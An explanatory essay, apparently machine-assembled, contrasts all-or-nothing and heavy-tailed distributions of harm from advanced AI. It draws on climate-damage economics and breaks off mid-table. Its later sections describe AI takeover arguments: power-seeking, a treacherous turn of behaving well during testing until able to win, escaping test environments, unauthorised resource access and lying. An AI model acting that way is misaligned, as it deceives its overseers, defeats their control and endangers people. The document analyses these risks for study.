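# Bimodal versus continuous heavy-tailed distributions of harm from advanced AI

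## What do "bimodal" and "heavy-tailed" mean when applied to harm?

Advanced AI, meaning systems that match or outdo people across a wide range of intellectual work, could do harm on very different scales. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) lists dangers including cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, the acquisition of biological weapons and loss of control over the AI systems themselves. Some such events would kill nobody and cost a company some money. Others might kill millions, and a number of researchers take seriously the possibility that everyone dies. A *harm distribution* assigns a probability to every possible size of loss, measured in deaths or money.

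Much of the public argument about AI concerns how large the risk is overall, but people also disagree, less explicitly, about how the possible harms are distributed. Many arguments about AI imply a *bimodal* distribution, in which things turn out either roughly fine or catastrophic, with little in between. Climate economists usually use a *heavy-tailed* distribution, in which damage can take any size and enormous values keep a small probability. Two people can agree on the expected number of deaths but disagree about the distribution, and they may then want different precautions.

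### Reading a harm distribution

Koessler and colleagues define risk as the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it is. The simplest statement of a risk therefore pairs one severity with one probability. In their example from US aviation, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. A harm distribution assigns probabilities across all severities.

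Insurers usually write it down as a set of *exceedance probabilities*. The exceedance probability of a loss x, written P(X > x), is the chance that harm turns out larger than x within a fixed period. *Exceedance Probability in Catastrophe Modeling* (2021), an article from the Casualty Actuarial Society, a professional body for insurance mathematicians, works through an invented case with five grades of hurricane. The worst has a 0.3% chance of striking in a given year and would cost 15 million. The next two have chances of 0.6% and 1.1% and would cost 8 million and 5 million. The chance of losing at least 5 million combines all three and comes to about 2%, or once in fifty years. With the two mildest grades included (3% for a loss of 3 million, 4% for a loss of 1 million), the chance of losing at least 1 million is about 9%.[^1]

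Multiplying each loss in the same table by its probability and adding the five results gives the *expected* loss, or mean, of 278,000 a year. This is a long-run average, and no single year brings a loss of that amount. The mean also equals the area under the exceedance curve, which plots P(X > x) for every x. This helps explain, further down, why some distributions have no finite mean.

A *mode* is a local peak in a probability distribution. The heights of adult men have one mode, near 180 centimetres in an example from Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*. A bimodal harm distribution has two modes, in this case one near "roughly fine" and one near "catastrophe", with little probability between them. In the limiting case, *all-or-nothing* harm, the loss is either negligible or total. If harm is *graded* instead, probability covers all sizes of loss, with no gap in the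 middle. On an exceedance curve, a gap appears as a flat stretch. If no disaster ever kills between 1 million and 100 million people, the chance of exceeding 1 million deaths is the same as the chance of exceeding 100 million.

AI has no long record of past losses from which to estimate the curve. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) borrow a standard insurance model that treats the frequency of harmful events separately from the loss each one causes. They point out that even the most basic version of the model requires the analyst to know something about what could go wrong, and that many of the possible harms from frontier AI have neither happened nor occurred to anyone. Any harm distribution for AI therefore rests on judgement much more than an insurer's curve for hurricanes does.

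### Power-law tails and the ratio rule

The *tail* of a harm distribution is the part that covers the largest losses. Newman compares human heights with city populations to show how much tails can differ. The tallest man on record stood 272 centimetres and the shortest 57, a ratio of 4.8. The ratio between the populations of the largest American city and the smallest town is at least 150,000.

A distribution is *heavy-tailed* when the probability of exceeding a given size falls more slowly than any exponential as that size grows.[^2] Under an exponential distribution, which Carpenter and colleagues use for the size of losses in their simplest case, each further tenfold increase in size is far less likely than the last. Suppose that disaster death tolls followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 million. Of the disasters that killed more than 1 million people, about one in 8,000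 would kill more than 10 million. Of those that killed more than 10 million, practically none would reach 100 million.

Power laws behave differently. The standard form is the Pareto distribution, which in terms of exceedance probabilities reads:

P(X > x) = q · (x₀ / x)^α, for any x of at least x₀

Here x₀ is the size of harm at which the power law starts, q is the chance that harm exceeds x₀, and α (alpha) is the *tail exponent*, which sets how fast the tail falls. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, a review of very heavy tails in finance and insurance, give the formula without q, for losses that always reach x₀. Multiplying by q allows for harm below x₀. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007) explains why the formula needs a starting size: few real phenomena follow a power law over their whole range, and more often it holds only above some minimum.

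One property of this formula matters more than the rest. Take a disaster that has exceeded x deaths, and ask for the chance that it also exceeds 10x. Every disaster that exceeds 10x also exceeds x, so the answer is one exceedance probability divided by the other:

P(X > 10x, given X > x) = q · (x₀ / 10x)^α ÷ q · (x₀ / x)^α = 10^−α

The quantities q, x₀ and x all cancel, leaving only α. With α = 2 the chance is 1%, with α = 1 it is 10%, and with α = 0.5 it is about 32%. Under this *ratio rule*, harm ten times larger is 10^α times rarer, wherever on the scale one starts. *Probability Distributions in Complex Systems* (2007) gives the example of city sizes, which follow the rule with an exponent of about 1, so roughly a tenth as many cities have more than 100,000 inhabitants as have more than 10,000. Newman shows that power laws are the only distributions that look the same at every scale in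 this way. Applied to deaths, the rule means that a disaster that has killed 100 million people is as likely to reach 1 billion as one that has killed 1 million is to reach 10 million.

The literature uses more than one convention for the exponent. Newman's exponent describes how common each exact size is, and it is always one larger than the tail exponent α. His figure of 1.80 for the intensity of wars between 1816 and 1980 therefore corresponds to α = 0.80.

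### When the mean is infinite

The ratio rule also determines whether expected harm is finite. Divide the scale of harm into tenfold bands, such as 1 million to 10 million and 10 million to 100 million, continuing without end. The mean is the area under the exceedance curve, so each band contributes its width multiplied by the height of the curve over it. From one band to the next, the width grows by a factor of 10 and the height shrinks by a factor of 10^α, so the contribution changes by a factor of 10^(1−α).

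With α = 2, each band adds a tenth of what the band below it added, and the sum approaches a finite limit. With α = 1, every band adds the same amount, and the sum grows without limit. With α = 0.5, each band adds about 3.2 times as much as the one before. An uncapped power law therefore has an infinite mean whenever α is 1 or less. Above 1 the mean is finite, but it rises steeply as α approaches 1. The average size of events that exceed x₀ is α/(α − 1) times x₀, or 2x₀ for α = 2 and 11x₀ for α = 1.1.

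Chen and Wang illustrate the infinite case with the St. Petersburg game. A player tosses a coin until it lands tails. The prize is 2 dollars if that happens on the first toss, and it doubles with each additional toss. Each doubling of the prize halves its probability, so every possible length of game adds one dollar to the expected payoff. Because the game has no maximum length, the expected payoff is infinite, yet few people would pay more than 20 dollars to play.

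Newman discusses what an infinite mean amounts to in practice. Any real record contains finitely many events, each of finite size, so its average is always finite. But the average does not settle on a fixed value as the record grows. It can stay low for a long time and then jump when one enormous event arrives, so it is a poor predictor of the next stretch of the record.

The mean number of deaths cannot be infinite, because no disaster can kill more people than exist, at present about 8 billion, and a distribution with a *cap* always has a finite mean. (Strictly speaking, a capped distribution is also never heavy-tailed, since its exceedance probability drops to zero at the cap; the term then describes the curve below that point.) Chen and Wang address the same objection about money, which is also finite. They answer that infinite-mean models often fit the data on losses better, and they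 warn that bounding such a model can give varying or even misleading results. Any sensible model of deaths has to include the cap, but the warning is still partly relevant. When α is below 1, the largest bands still supply most of the mean, so the mean depends heavily on where the cap is and on the shape of the curve just below it.

### Two illustrative distributions

Two invented distributions make the contrast concrete. Each describes the total number of deaths from AI over some fixed period.

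*Distribution A* is all-or-nothing. There is a 1% chance that all 8 billion people die, and otherwise nobody does.

*Distribution B* is graded. It gives a 45% chance of more than 1 million deaths, and above that size the power law holds with α = 0.5, up to a cap at 8 billion. B moves the probability that an uncapped curve would place beyond 8 billion to exactly 8 billion, as a *point mass* (probability concentrated on a single outcome). In the remaining 55% of cases the toll is 1 million or less, which B counts as no deaths for simplicity.

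| Size of harm | Probability under A | Probability under B |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1 million deaths | 1% | 45% |
| More than 10 million | 1% | 14.2% |
| More than 100 million | 1% | 4.5% |
| More than 800 million | 1% | 1.6% |
| All 8 billion | 1% | 0.5% |

The probabilities in column A stay flat. Column B follows the ratio rule, with each tenfold step multiplying the probability by about 0.32, from 45% to 14.2% to 4.5%, and again from 1.6% to 0.5%.

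Both distributions have about 80 million expected deaths. These numbers serve only to give two very different shapes the same expected total, and **none of them is an estimate of the risk from AI**. An exponent of 0.5 gives an extremely heavy tail. The lowest fitted exponents that Chen and Wang collect are around 0.6, for example for financial losses from cyber incidents and from accidents at nuclear power plants.

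Whether A or B is acceptable depends on the safety rule. Koessler and colleagues note that a limit on acceptable risk can be a single figure, such as an expected value, or several pairs of likelihood and severity. A and B would both pass or both fail a limit on expected deaths. A rule that allows at most a 5% chance of more than 10 million deaths would admit A and exclude B, while one that allows at most a 0.7% chance of extinction would do the reverse.

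### Why a distribution can be both

"Bimodal" and "heavy-tailed" describe different features of a distribution, so a distribution of harm can be both. It is bimodal if probability concentrates around two separate levels of harm, and heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a given loss falls slowly as that loss becomes very large.

A distribution can be both bimodal and heavy-tailed. Suppose there is a 95% chance of fewer than 1,000 deaths, a 5% chance of more than 50 million, and nothing in between, and that above 50 million the ratio rule holds with α = 0.5. The wide gap makes this distribution bimodal, and the upper cluster has a heavy tail, with a 1.6% chance of more than 500 million deaths and a 0.5% chance of more than 5 billion. Someone might hold this view if they thought that a dangerous AI system would either stay under control or escape it, and that the damage after an escape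 could vary enormously. Even B has a small spike at its cap, and the number of peaks a reader sees can also depend on whether the scale is linear or logarithmic. The substantive disagreement is over how much probability belongs to the middle of the range, where disasters kill many people but far from everyone.

### Three distributions that people confuse

The harm distribution describes how much is lost. People discussing AI risk often confuse it with a different distribution, most commonly one over the unknown *probability* of catastrophe.

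Suppose one person is sure that AI will kill everyone or no one, and thinks the chance that it kills everyone is equally likely to be 0.2% or 1.8%. These figures average to a 1% chance of extinction, so her harm distribution is exactly A. A second person, who thinks the chance is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2%, also arrives at A. Her doubt about the probability has two peaks while his is spread evenly, but this difference doesn't affect the sizes of harm they expect. The doubt still matters for other purposes, since new evidence might move her towards one of her two figures.

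In *What are the odds?*, a commentary on a taxonomy of AI existential risk, Grossi (2025) writes P(D) for the probability of doom and distinguishes risk from uncertainty in estimating it. Doom either happens or does not, so we can't infer from an estimate of P(D), however uncertain, how many people die in the futures without doom. Wide disagreement about P(D) is therefore not evidence that harm comes in a graded range of sizes.

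A third distribution concerns the *value of the long-run future*. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a Forethought essay by MacAskill and Assadi, rejects a claim about this distribution that it calls *Dichotomy*, which says that the difference intelligent life of human origin makes to the value of the universe is "very strongly bimodal, no matter what actions we take". On this view, possible futures cluster near zero value or at some high value, few lie in between, and nothing we do can move them outside the two clusters.

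A disaster's death toll can be a poor measure of how much long-run value it destroys. An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction or the permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential, and the loss of potential need not involve any deaths. MacAskill and Assadi mention a stable global totalitarian regime from which the world never escapes, and a misaligned AI that takes power from humanity but conserves the species, much as people conserve giant pandas. If such a takeover killed no one, it would count as zero on a scale of deaths despite destroying nearly all long-run value. Conversely, a disaster that killed 800 million people would be worse than any war on record, but if the survivors rebuilt, the value of the next million years might hardly change.

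[^1]: The article gives 8.73% because it multiplies the probabilities as if the storms were independent. But it also assumes at most one hurricane a year, in which case the probabilities add up to 9%.

[^2]: Usage varies. *Probability Distributions in Complex Systems* uses "heavy tail" only for power laws with an exponent below 2, and Chen and Wang call a power law "extremely heavy-tailed" when the exponent is 1 or less.

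## Why do climate economists model damage as continuous with a heavy tail?

Climate economists estimate harm by following a chain of causes. People emit greenhouse gases, the gases warm the planet, and the warming reduces what the world economy can produce. Every quantity in the chain can take any value over a wide range, so the harm can too. An *integrated assessment model* puts the whole chain into one set of equations, so that economists can compare the cost of cutting emissions with the damage the cuts would avoid. The best-known model of this kind is DICE, developed by the Yale economist William Nordhaus.

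### From emissions to lost output

Before the industrial revolution the atmosphere held about 280 parts per million (ppm) of carbon dioxide. How much warming a higher concentration brings depends on *climate sensitivity*, the eventual rise in average global temperature after a doubling of carbon dioxide. Weitzman (2012), in *GHG Targets as Insurance Against Catastrophic Climate Damages*, uses the standard formula:

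T = S × ln(G / 280) ÷ ln 2

Here T is the warming in degrees Celsius, S is climate sensitivity, and G is the concentration of all greenhouse gases, expressed as the equivalent amount of carbon dioxide. At 560 ppm, twice the preindustrial level, T equals S. At 700 ppm, a sensitivity of 3 gives about 4 degrees of warming, and 6 gives about 8. The oceans absorb heat slowly, so the highest temperatures would take centuries to reach.

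A *damage function* then turns each temperature into a share of output lost. The 2008 version of DICE uses a quadratic form:

Loss = aT² ÷ (1 + aT²), with a = 0.002388

While the loss is small, doubling the warming roughly quadruples it. Weitzman, a Harvard economist, thought this far too mild at high temperatures, and in the 2012 paper he proposed a steeper function:

Loss = 1 − 1 ÷ (1 + (T/20.46)² + (T/6.081)^6.754)

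The squared term reproduces the one in DICE. The last term is negligible at 2 degrees and dominates by 6.

| Warming | Output lost in DICE (2008) | Output lost under Weitzman's function |
|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 1% | 1% |
| 4°C | 4% | 9% |
| 6°C | 8% | 50% |
| 12°C | 26% | 99% |

The two functions agree at 2 degrees, so we can't use evidence about mild warming to determine which is right. Weitzman (2009) says in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* that economists can fit almost any function to the damage at low temperatures, and that they extend the quadratic to high temperatures mainly because it is familiar and convenient. But his own figures for 6 and 12 degrees are also judgements.

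Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, shows how little damage DICE's quadratic formula assigns to extreme warming. Under this formula, 10 degrees of warming costs 19% of output. If that warming arrived in two centuries, after steady growth of 2% a year, the world would be 44 times richer than today instead of 55 times, the same as if it had grown at 1.9% a year without the warming. He contrasts this with a physiological study of heat stress, which found that 11 or 12 degrees of warming would expose more than half of today's population, at least once a year, to heat that kills within about six hours. He adds that Nordhaus meant the formula only for low temperatures.

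### The tail of climate sensitivity

In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, judged that climate sensitivity was likely to lie between 2 and 4.5 degrees, with a best estimate of 3, but it could not exclude much higher values. In his 2012 paper, Weitzman took this to mean a 50% chance of more than 3 degrees and a 15% chance of more than 4.5. He then drew three different curves through those two points.

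| Climate sensitivity above | Pareto (heavy tail) | Lognormal (intermediate) | Normal (thin tail) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6°C | 6.4% | 3.8% | 1.9% |
| 10°C | 1.4% | 0.1% | less than 0.0001% |
| 12°C | 0.8% | 0.02% | practically zero |

The Pareto curve has a tail exponent of about 3, so a sensitivity twice as high is about eight times rarer. This tail is much thinner than the infinite-mean tails in the previous section.

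Feedbacks offer a physical reason for a long upper tail. Without them, doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by about 1.2 degrees. But warming causes changes that add more warming. If each degree produces a fraction g of another degree, which in turn produces more, the total warming, called climate sensitivity, is 1.2 ÷ (1 − g). Sensitivity is 3 degrees when g is 0.6, 6 degrees when g is 0.8, and 12 degrees when g is 0.9. Equal increases in g therefore produce larger and larger increases in temperature, so even a symmetrical, thin-tailed uncertainty about g gives sensitivity a long upper tail. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) adds 0.067 to g for greenhouse gases that thawing soils and other natural stores would release. With this addition, sensitivity has a 5% chance of exceeding 11.5 degrees, rather than 7.

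Weitzman's inputs were open to challenge. He took the 7-degree figure from 22 published studies, by averaging the level that each gave a 5% chance of exceeding. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, objects that combining studies with partly independent evidence should narrow the range, and that averaging their extremes discards this information. Weitzman had replied to an earlier version of the objection that most climate scientists regard the studies as rival models, and that even a 2% chance of such warming would disturb him. Later evidence suggests a thinner tail. In 2021 the IPCC narrowed its likely range to 2.5 to 4 degrees and put the very likely range at 2 to 5, which makes a 15% chance of more than 4.5 degrees look too high.

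Even with the older figures, extreme warming adds much to the expected loss only when a heavy tail for temperature is combined with a steep damage function. For doubled carbon dioxide, outcomes above 6 degrees add about 0.2% of output to the expected loss under the thin-tailed normal curve and the DICE damage function. Switching to either the Pareto curve or the steeper damage function raises this to about 1%, and switching to both raises it to about 5%. Policy should therefore consider the tail of harm, which depends on both the temperature distribution and the damage function.

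### The dismal theorem

According to the *dismal theorem*, which Weitzman published in 2009, the expected welfare loss from an uncertain catastrophe has no finite limit under certain assumptions.

The model has a present and a future about two centuries away. Future consumption, after subtracting all climate damage, varies around a known average. The theorem needs four assumptions:

- Nobody knows the *scale parameter*, which determines how widely the logarithm of future consumption can vary.
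- People learn about the scale parameter by Bayesian updating, meaning that they revise a starting belief as evidence comes in. They have only a finite number of observations, and their starting belief rules out no value of the parameter, however large.
- People are averse to risk, so an extra unit of consumption is worth more to them the poorer they are.
- Nothing they know in advance puts a floor under consumption.

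If people knew the scale parameter, the logarithm of consumption could follow a normal curve, and disastrously low values would be rare enough to keep the expected loss finite. Because they don't know it, they have to average over normal curves of every possible scale, weighting each by how plausible it is given the evidence. The widest curves get very little weight but supply nearly all the probability far from the centre. The average is a *Student-t* distribution, which resembles a normal curve in the middle but has power-law tails. More observations make these tails fall off faster, but no finite number makes them thin, because extreme events are too rare for anyone to learn their frequency from experience.

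The last step compares how fast the probability of ruin falls with how fast its harm grows. Weitzman considers a relative risk aversion of about 2 plausible, which means that each halving of consumption makes an extra unit four times as valuable. Suppose that the probability density of the logarithm of consumption falls with the tenth power of distance from the average. Then going from 10 halvings to 20 makes an outcome about a thousand times less likely, but makes an extra unit of consumption about a million times more valuable. Going from 20 to 40 makes the outcome about a thousand times less likely again, but makes an extra unit about a trillion times more valuable. The expected value of an extra unit therefore grows without limit as more of the tail is included, and so does the expected loss of welfare if risk aversion is above 1. With a steeper power law, the same growth would start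 further out in the tail.

An economy can't lose more than all of its output, but the loss of welfare grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. Halving average consumption ten times leaves about a thousandth of it, which nobody could live on, so Weitzman adds a floor that represents death. He sets it by how much consumption people would give up to reduce their risk of dying, or in this case civilisation's risk of ending. The expected value of an extra unit of consumption is then finite, and the theorem describes how it grows without limit as the value placed on survival increases.

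One of his examples shows how large the finite numbers can be. If civilisation has a 0.5% chance of ending, and its survival is valued at 1,000 times a year's consumption, people with a risk aversion of 2 would give up about 83% of their consumption to remove the risk.[^3] The example has only two outcomes, survival and the end of civilisation, so the large figure comes entirely from the value of survival and doesn't depend on a heavy tail.

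In the previous section's example, the harm distribution stayed all-or-nothing despite uncertainty about the probability of doom. Uncertainty about the scale parameter makes the tail heavier, because it means averaging graded distributions of different widths. Weitzman's argument can therefore explain why a graded distribution of harm should have a heavy tail, but not why harm should be graded.

### When does the tail dominate?

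Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, accepted that Weitzman had made an important point about how analysts choose probability distributions, but argued that Weitzman's dismal theorem holds only under limited conditions. His 2010 paper uses building rules near an earthquake fault to distinguish three cases. Planners might first consider only earthquakes with at least a 1% chance each year, then include those with a 0.1% chance, then 0.01%. If the safe distance from the fault hardly changes as they include rarer earthquakes, the tail is irrelevant. If the distance changes a good deal but levels off, there is *weak tail dominance*. If it keeps growing however rare the earthquakes they include, there is *strong tail dominance*, the case the dismal theorem describes, and no best policy exists.

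To find out when this happens, Nordhaus simplifies the model. Suppose that for very low consumption c the probability density is proportional to c^k, so that a smaller k means a heavier tail of disasters. An extra unit of consumption is worth c^−η, where η is relative risk aversion. Multiplying the two gives c^(k−η). Strong tail dominance requires the area under this curve near zero to be infinite, which happens when η is at least k + 1. It also requires that consumption can approach zero, and that an extra unit becomes infinitely valuable as it does. Weitzman's result holds for any positive risk aversion because he assumes that the *logarithm* of consumption has a power-law tail, which puts far more probability near zero than any of these curves.

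Nordhaus doubts that people value survival in this way. If they did, they would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance of impact, even one in 10^1,000,000. He also points out that the theorem does not include policies. If no available measure could prevent the worst outcomes, those outcomes would not affect the choice of policy, however much they added to the expected loss.

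Nordhaus then looks for strong tail dominance in two data sets. The first is a 400,000-year record of temperature and carbon dioxide from an ice core drilled at Vostok in Antarctica. Carbon dioxide warms the planet, but warming also releases carbon dioxide, so the simple correlation between them overstates climate sensitivity. He therefore treats the estimate from that correlation, about 12 degrees, as an upper limit. The second data set covers economic collapses in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Output per person fell by more than half in about 1% of the ten-year periods he examined. He estimates a power-law exponent of about 4.2 for the whole sample of collapses. He concludes that with an exponent of 3, the dismal theorem would hold only if risk aversion were at least 4, which is higher than economists normally observe.

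The second test is weak evidence about a global catastrophe because each collapse struck one country while the rest of the world could still trade and send aid. In the few cases where output fell by more than 70%, the estimated exponent drops to about 2.4, with a wide margin of error, so the tail may get heavier for the largest losses. Weitzman argued in 2009 that even an upper limit on climate sensitivity would leave the size of the damage uncertain, because nobody knows how much welfare the highest possible temperatures would destroy.

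*Testing the dismal theorem* estimates the tail exponent of the *social cost of carbon*, the damage from one extra tonne of carbon dioxide, in three widely used climate models. Two of the models don't support the theorem, but the third does at low discount rates, which give more weight to the distant future. Ikefuji, Laeven and colleagues added random shocks to a version of Nordhaus's model and found that its results were very sensitive to heavy tails under the power-law utility that Nordhaus and Weitzman both use. They also identified which utility functions avoid this problem. The result therefore depends heavily on how an economist represents aversion to ruin.

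In his 2011 reply, Weitzman keeps most of the practical argument. He calls infinity "a side show" and says that the willingness to pay to avoid climate catastrophe is obviously less than 100% of output. Adding a floor or cutting off the tail makes the answer finite, but the answer then depends on exactly where the floor or cut-off lies, which nobody knows how to choose. He illustrates this with a rough calculation. Americans behave as though preventing one death were worth about $10 million, or 200 years of average income. If 10 degrees of warming amounted to the death of humanity and had a 1 in 20 chance, each person should be willing to give up about ten years' income to avoid it. Discounting the distant future would lower the figure, and valuing humanity above the sum of its members would raise it, perhaps by a lot.

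The result of a cost-benefit analysis can change greatly with assumptions about temperatures that nobody has experienced. This claim is more convincing than the stronger claim that expected climate damage is infinite, which the evidence does not show.

### Tipping points and current damage estimates

Climate economists treat some parts of the climate system as having *tipping points*, thresholds beyond which those parts change abruptly or irreversibly. Nordhaus lists the reversal of the Atlantic's overturning circulation, the disintegration of ice sheets and the death of the Amazon rainforest. Weitzman cites a 2009 survey of 52 experts on five such changes. Their answers implied that around 6 degrees of warming would trigger about three of the five.

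Some models include these thresholds directly. In 2004 Keller, Bolker and Bradford added an uncertain threshold for the collapse of the Atlantic circulation to a model of economic growth. They found that even modest damage from an irreversible collapse could justify substantial emission cuts. In 2021 Dietz, Rising, Stoerk and Wagner combined published research on eight tipping points. In their main estimate, the tipping points raise the social cost of carbon by about 25%, with roughly a 10% chance that they more than double it. The distribution of damage is still continuous because the thresholds lie at different temperatures and many of the changes would take decades or centuries.

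Estimates of ordinary damage have changed at least as much. *Few and not so far between*, a statistical review of earlier damage estimates, found that duplicated estimates and omitted variables had led researchers to understate how fast damage rises with temperature. Its preferred damage function makes the 2015 social cost of carbon three to four times as high as in the 2013 version of DICE. Nordhaus's own estimate of the loss at 3 degrees has also risen, from about 2% of output in the 2008 formula to 3.1% in the version of DICE that he published with Lint Barrage in 2024.

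Some estimates are much higher, but they are disputed. Bilal and Känzig, in a 2024 working paper, estimated that one degree of global warming lowers world output by about 12%. A prominent paper in *Nature* by Kotz, Levermann and Wenz projected that climate change would reduce incomes by 19% by mid-century. The journal retracted it in December 2025 after critics showed that faulty data for Uzbekistan had strongly affected the result. Economists in 2026 still disagree widely about the damage from even moderate warming, but mostly about how steeply damage rises, and few of them expect warming to do either no harm or total harm.

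### Why the continuous form suits climate

Scientists can measure the cause of the harm, the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air. Air bubbles in Antarctic ice show that over the past 800,000 years it never rose above 300 ppm until modern times. By 2011 it had passed 390 ppm.

Damage also generally increases with emissions, because more carbon dioxide causes more warming. A partial cut in emissions therefore removes part of the risk. With Weitzman's Pareto curve, the chance of eventually warming by 10 degrees or more is 0.2% at 400 ppm and 4.8% at 800 ppm. Limiting the concentration to 600 ppm, without reaching 400 ppm, still lowers the chance to 1.9%.

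Finally, the world has already warmed by more than a degree, so economists can observe the damage from that much warming. They can compare hot years with cool ones and estimate how a little more heat affects harvests, health and output. The lower end of the damage function can therefore be based on experience, which Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues point out is mostly lacking for frontier AI. But Nordhaus noted in 2010 that few studies of climate impacts looked beyond 2.5 degrees, and at 6 degrees the choice between a loss of 8% and a loss of 50% was still a matter of judgement.

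[^3]: With a risk aversion of 2, and today's consumption set to 1, Weitzman's utility function is 1,001 − 1/C while civilisation survives and 0 if it ends. A 0.5% chance of civilisation ending lowers expected utility from 1,000 to 995. Utility is also 995 if civilisation is certain to survive but consumption falls to one sixth, so people would give up five sixths of their consumption, or 83%, to eliminate the risk.

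## Which arguments about AI imply all-or-nothing harm, and which imply a graded range?

The best-known argument for all-or-nothing harm from AI describes a contest between people and AI systems for control of the world. The loss depends almost entirely on who wins, whereas climate damage rises with emissions. Other writers expect AI to cause many separate harms, from small to enormous. Still others expect slow damage that could end in permanent collapse, so a gradual process need not produce a graded range of harm.

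### The takeover argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its standard form in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A superintelligence is a system that far surpasses people at almost every intellectual task. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, traces the danger to two of Bostrom's claims. The *orthogonality thesis* is that a system with any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. The *instrumental convergence thesis* is that systems with very different final goals have reason to take the same intermediate steps, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. In Bostrom's illustration, a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips gets rid of people, without malice, because they might switch it off and their bodies contain material it could use.

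*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, contrasts power-seeking AI with ordinary accidents such as a nuclear meltdown. A capable AI system whose goals conflict with ours would try to spread and to defeat the people containing it, whereas radioactive contamination is hard to clean up but doesn't resist. The size of a meltdown depends on physical facts such as how much fuel was in the reactor and which way the wind blew, while the outcome of a contest with an AI system depends on who is stronger. If the system won and could always use more resources, it would have no obvious reason to stop halfway.

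Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the starkest all-or-nothing argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that engineers train modern AI systems rather than design them part by part, so nobody can choose exactly what a system will pursue. They conclude that a superintelligence built this way would almost certainly pursue something other than human welfare, and that everyone would die, largely as a side effect. They also stress that people get only one attempt, because methods tested on systems too weak to overpower humanity must work the first time on a system that is strong enough. On this view, nearly all the probability is split between nobody building a superintelligence and everyone dying because somebody did.

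The claim that most goals lead to power-seeking is disputed. Several researchers have tried to prove a version of it mathematically, but Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that the leading theorems face five challenges. If he is right, takeover is less likely, or at least less well supported. This would lower the probability of catastrophic harm without necessarily raising the probability of intermediate harm.

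### The premises that empty the middle

Power-seeking alone doesn't make harm all-or-nothing. An AI system might try to seize power too early and fail after causing a few billion dollars in damage. The takeover argument needs four further premises to exclude such outcomes.

The first argument for all-or-nothing harm assumes a fast gain in capability. If AI systems go from harmless to unstoppable within weeks, there is almost no time when they can do serious but only limited harm. Kasirzadeh describes a feedback loop that could cause such a jump: a superintelligence acquires computing power, which makes it more capable, which helps it acquire more. Carlsmith points out that feedback loops can also peter out. Factories for advanced chips cost billions of dollars, and some kinds of research need laboratories and physical experiments. If capability rises over many years instead, there will be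 a long period in which AI systems can steal money or disrupt a power grid but can't defeat everyone who opposes them. Harms of intermediate size then become more likely, and people have time to respond to what they see.

The argument also assumes that a system behaves well until it can win, which Bostrom calls the *treacherous turn*. A system that understands its situation would recognise that a failed attempt to take power would get it shut down or retrained, so it would cooperate during testing and perhaps for years after release. If this assumption is wrong, weaker systems would make clumsy attempts and people would catch them. Carlsmith calls these *warning shots*, and his examples are lying to people, breaking out of closed test environments and gaining unauthorised access to resources, some of which AI agents did in 2026. But he adds that a system may need much the same understanding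 to see the benefits of power as to see the danger of getting caught. In that case, the period of open, unsuccessful attempts could be very short even if capability grows slowly. Good behaviour by systems that are waiting for their chance can therefore leave few or no harms of intermediate size, even without a sudden jump in capability.

The all-or-nothing argument also requires that either people keep control or AI systems take it. Bostrom writes of a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough for one system or group to dominate the world. Carlsmith shows that the argument doesn't need a single dominant system or group. No single person or institution rules the world today, but chimpanzees still have no say in it, and many competing AI systems could leave people in the same position. Intermediate levels of harm become possible if the two sides can share power, for instance by confining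 a misaligned system (one with goals its developers did not intend) to some limited domain. Carlsmith doubts that such an arrangement would last, because a system with long-term goals would keep looking for ways to gain more power. Intermediate harm is also possible if the sides are evenly matched. AI systems that still work for people might fight the others to a stalemate, and such a war could kill almost any number of people.

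Finally, the losers must be unable to recover. Survivors rebuild after most disasters, but an AI system in control of the world could stop them from doing so. If this premise fails, a takeover might end after ten years. Carlsmith mentions a system with so many hidden copies that people could destroy them all only by shutting down the internet or wrecking every computer. Such a reset would be among the most expensive events in history, but people would still control their future.

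### A takeover that kills nobody

These premises concern control over the world, which people could lose without dying. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne distinguish four outcomes. In *extinction*, nobody survives. In *near-extinction*, the population falls drastically over thousands of years. In *loss of autonomy*, AI systems become so dominant that people can no longer make meaningful choices. In *loss of control*, AI systems hold political power but may leave people much freedom in their personal lives.

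Cappelen and his co-authors count the last outcome as survival. Carlsmith would probably count it as disempowerment if it were permanent and people had not chosen it, and he thinks such disempowerment is 95% likely to be an existential catastrophe. The same future can therefore be at opposite ends of two harm distributions.

Carlsmith gives reasons why a takeover might spare people. An AI system could gain much of its power peacefully, by providing valuable goods and services. Its developers might also have trained it not to harm people directly but failed to remove its tendency to seek power. However, killing people would be useful to a system if they threatened its plans or competed with it for resources, and biological weapons that are deadly to humans would not affect it.

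Suppose there is a 1% chance of a takeover. If every takeover kills everyone, deaths follow Distribution A. If half of all takeovers kill everyone and the rest kill nobody, deaths are still all-or-nothing, but the chance of 8 billion deaths falls to 0.5%. If the fighting could kill anywhere from a few thousand people to several billion before the AI side wins, deaths are graded, even though control is still all-or-nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares can treat deaths and control as a single scale because they expect a superintelligence to leave no survivors.

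### Carlsmith's probabilities

Carlsmith's report is a useful test of the all-or-nothing claim because it gives one probability for very costly failures and another for those failures growing into a takeover. His argument has six premises about the period up to 2070, and the probability he gives each one assumes that the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Probability | All premises so far |
|---|---|---|
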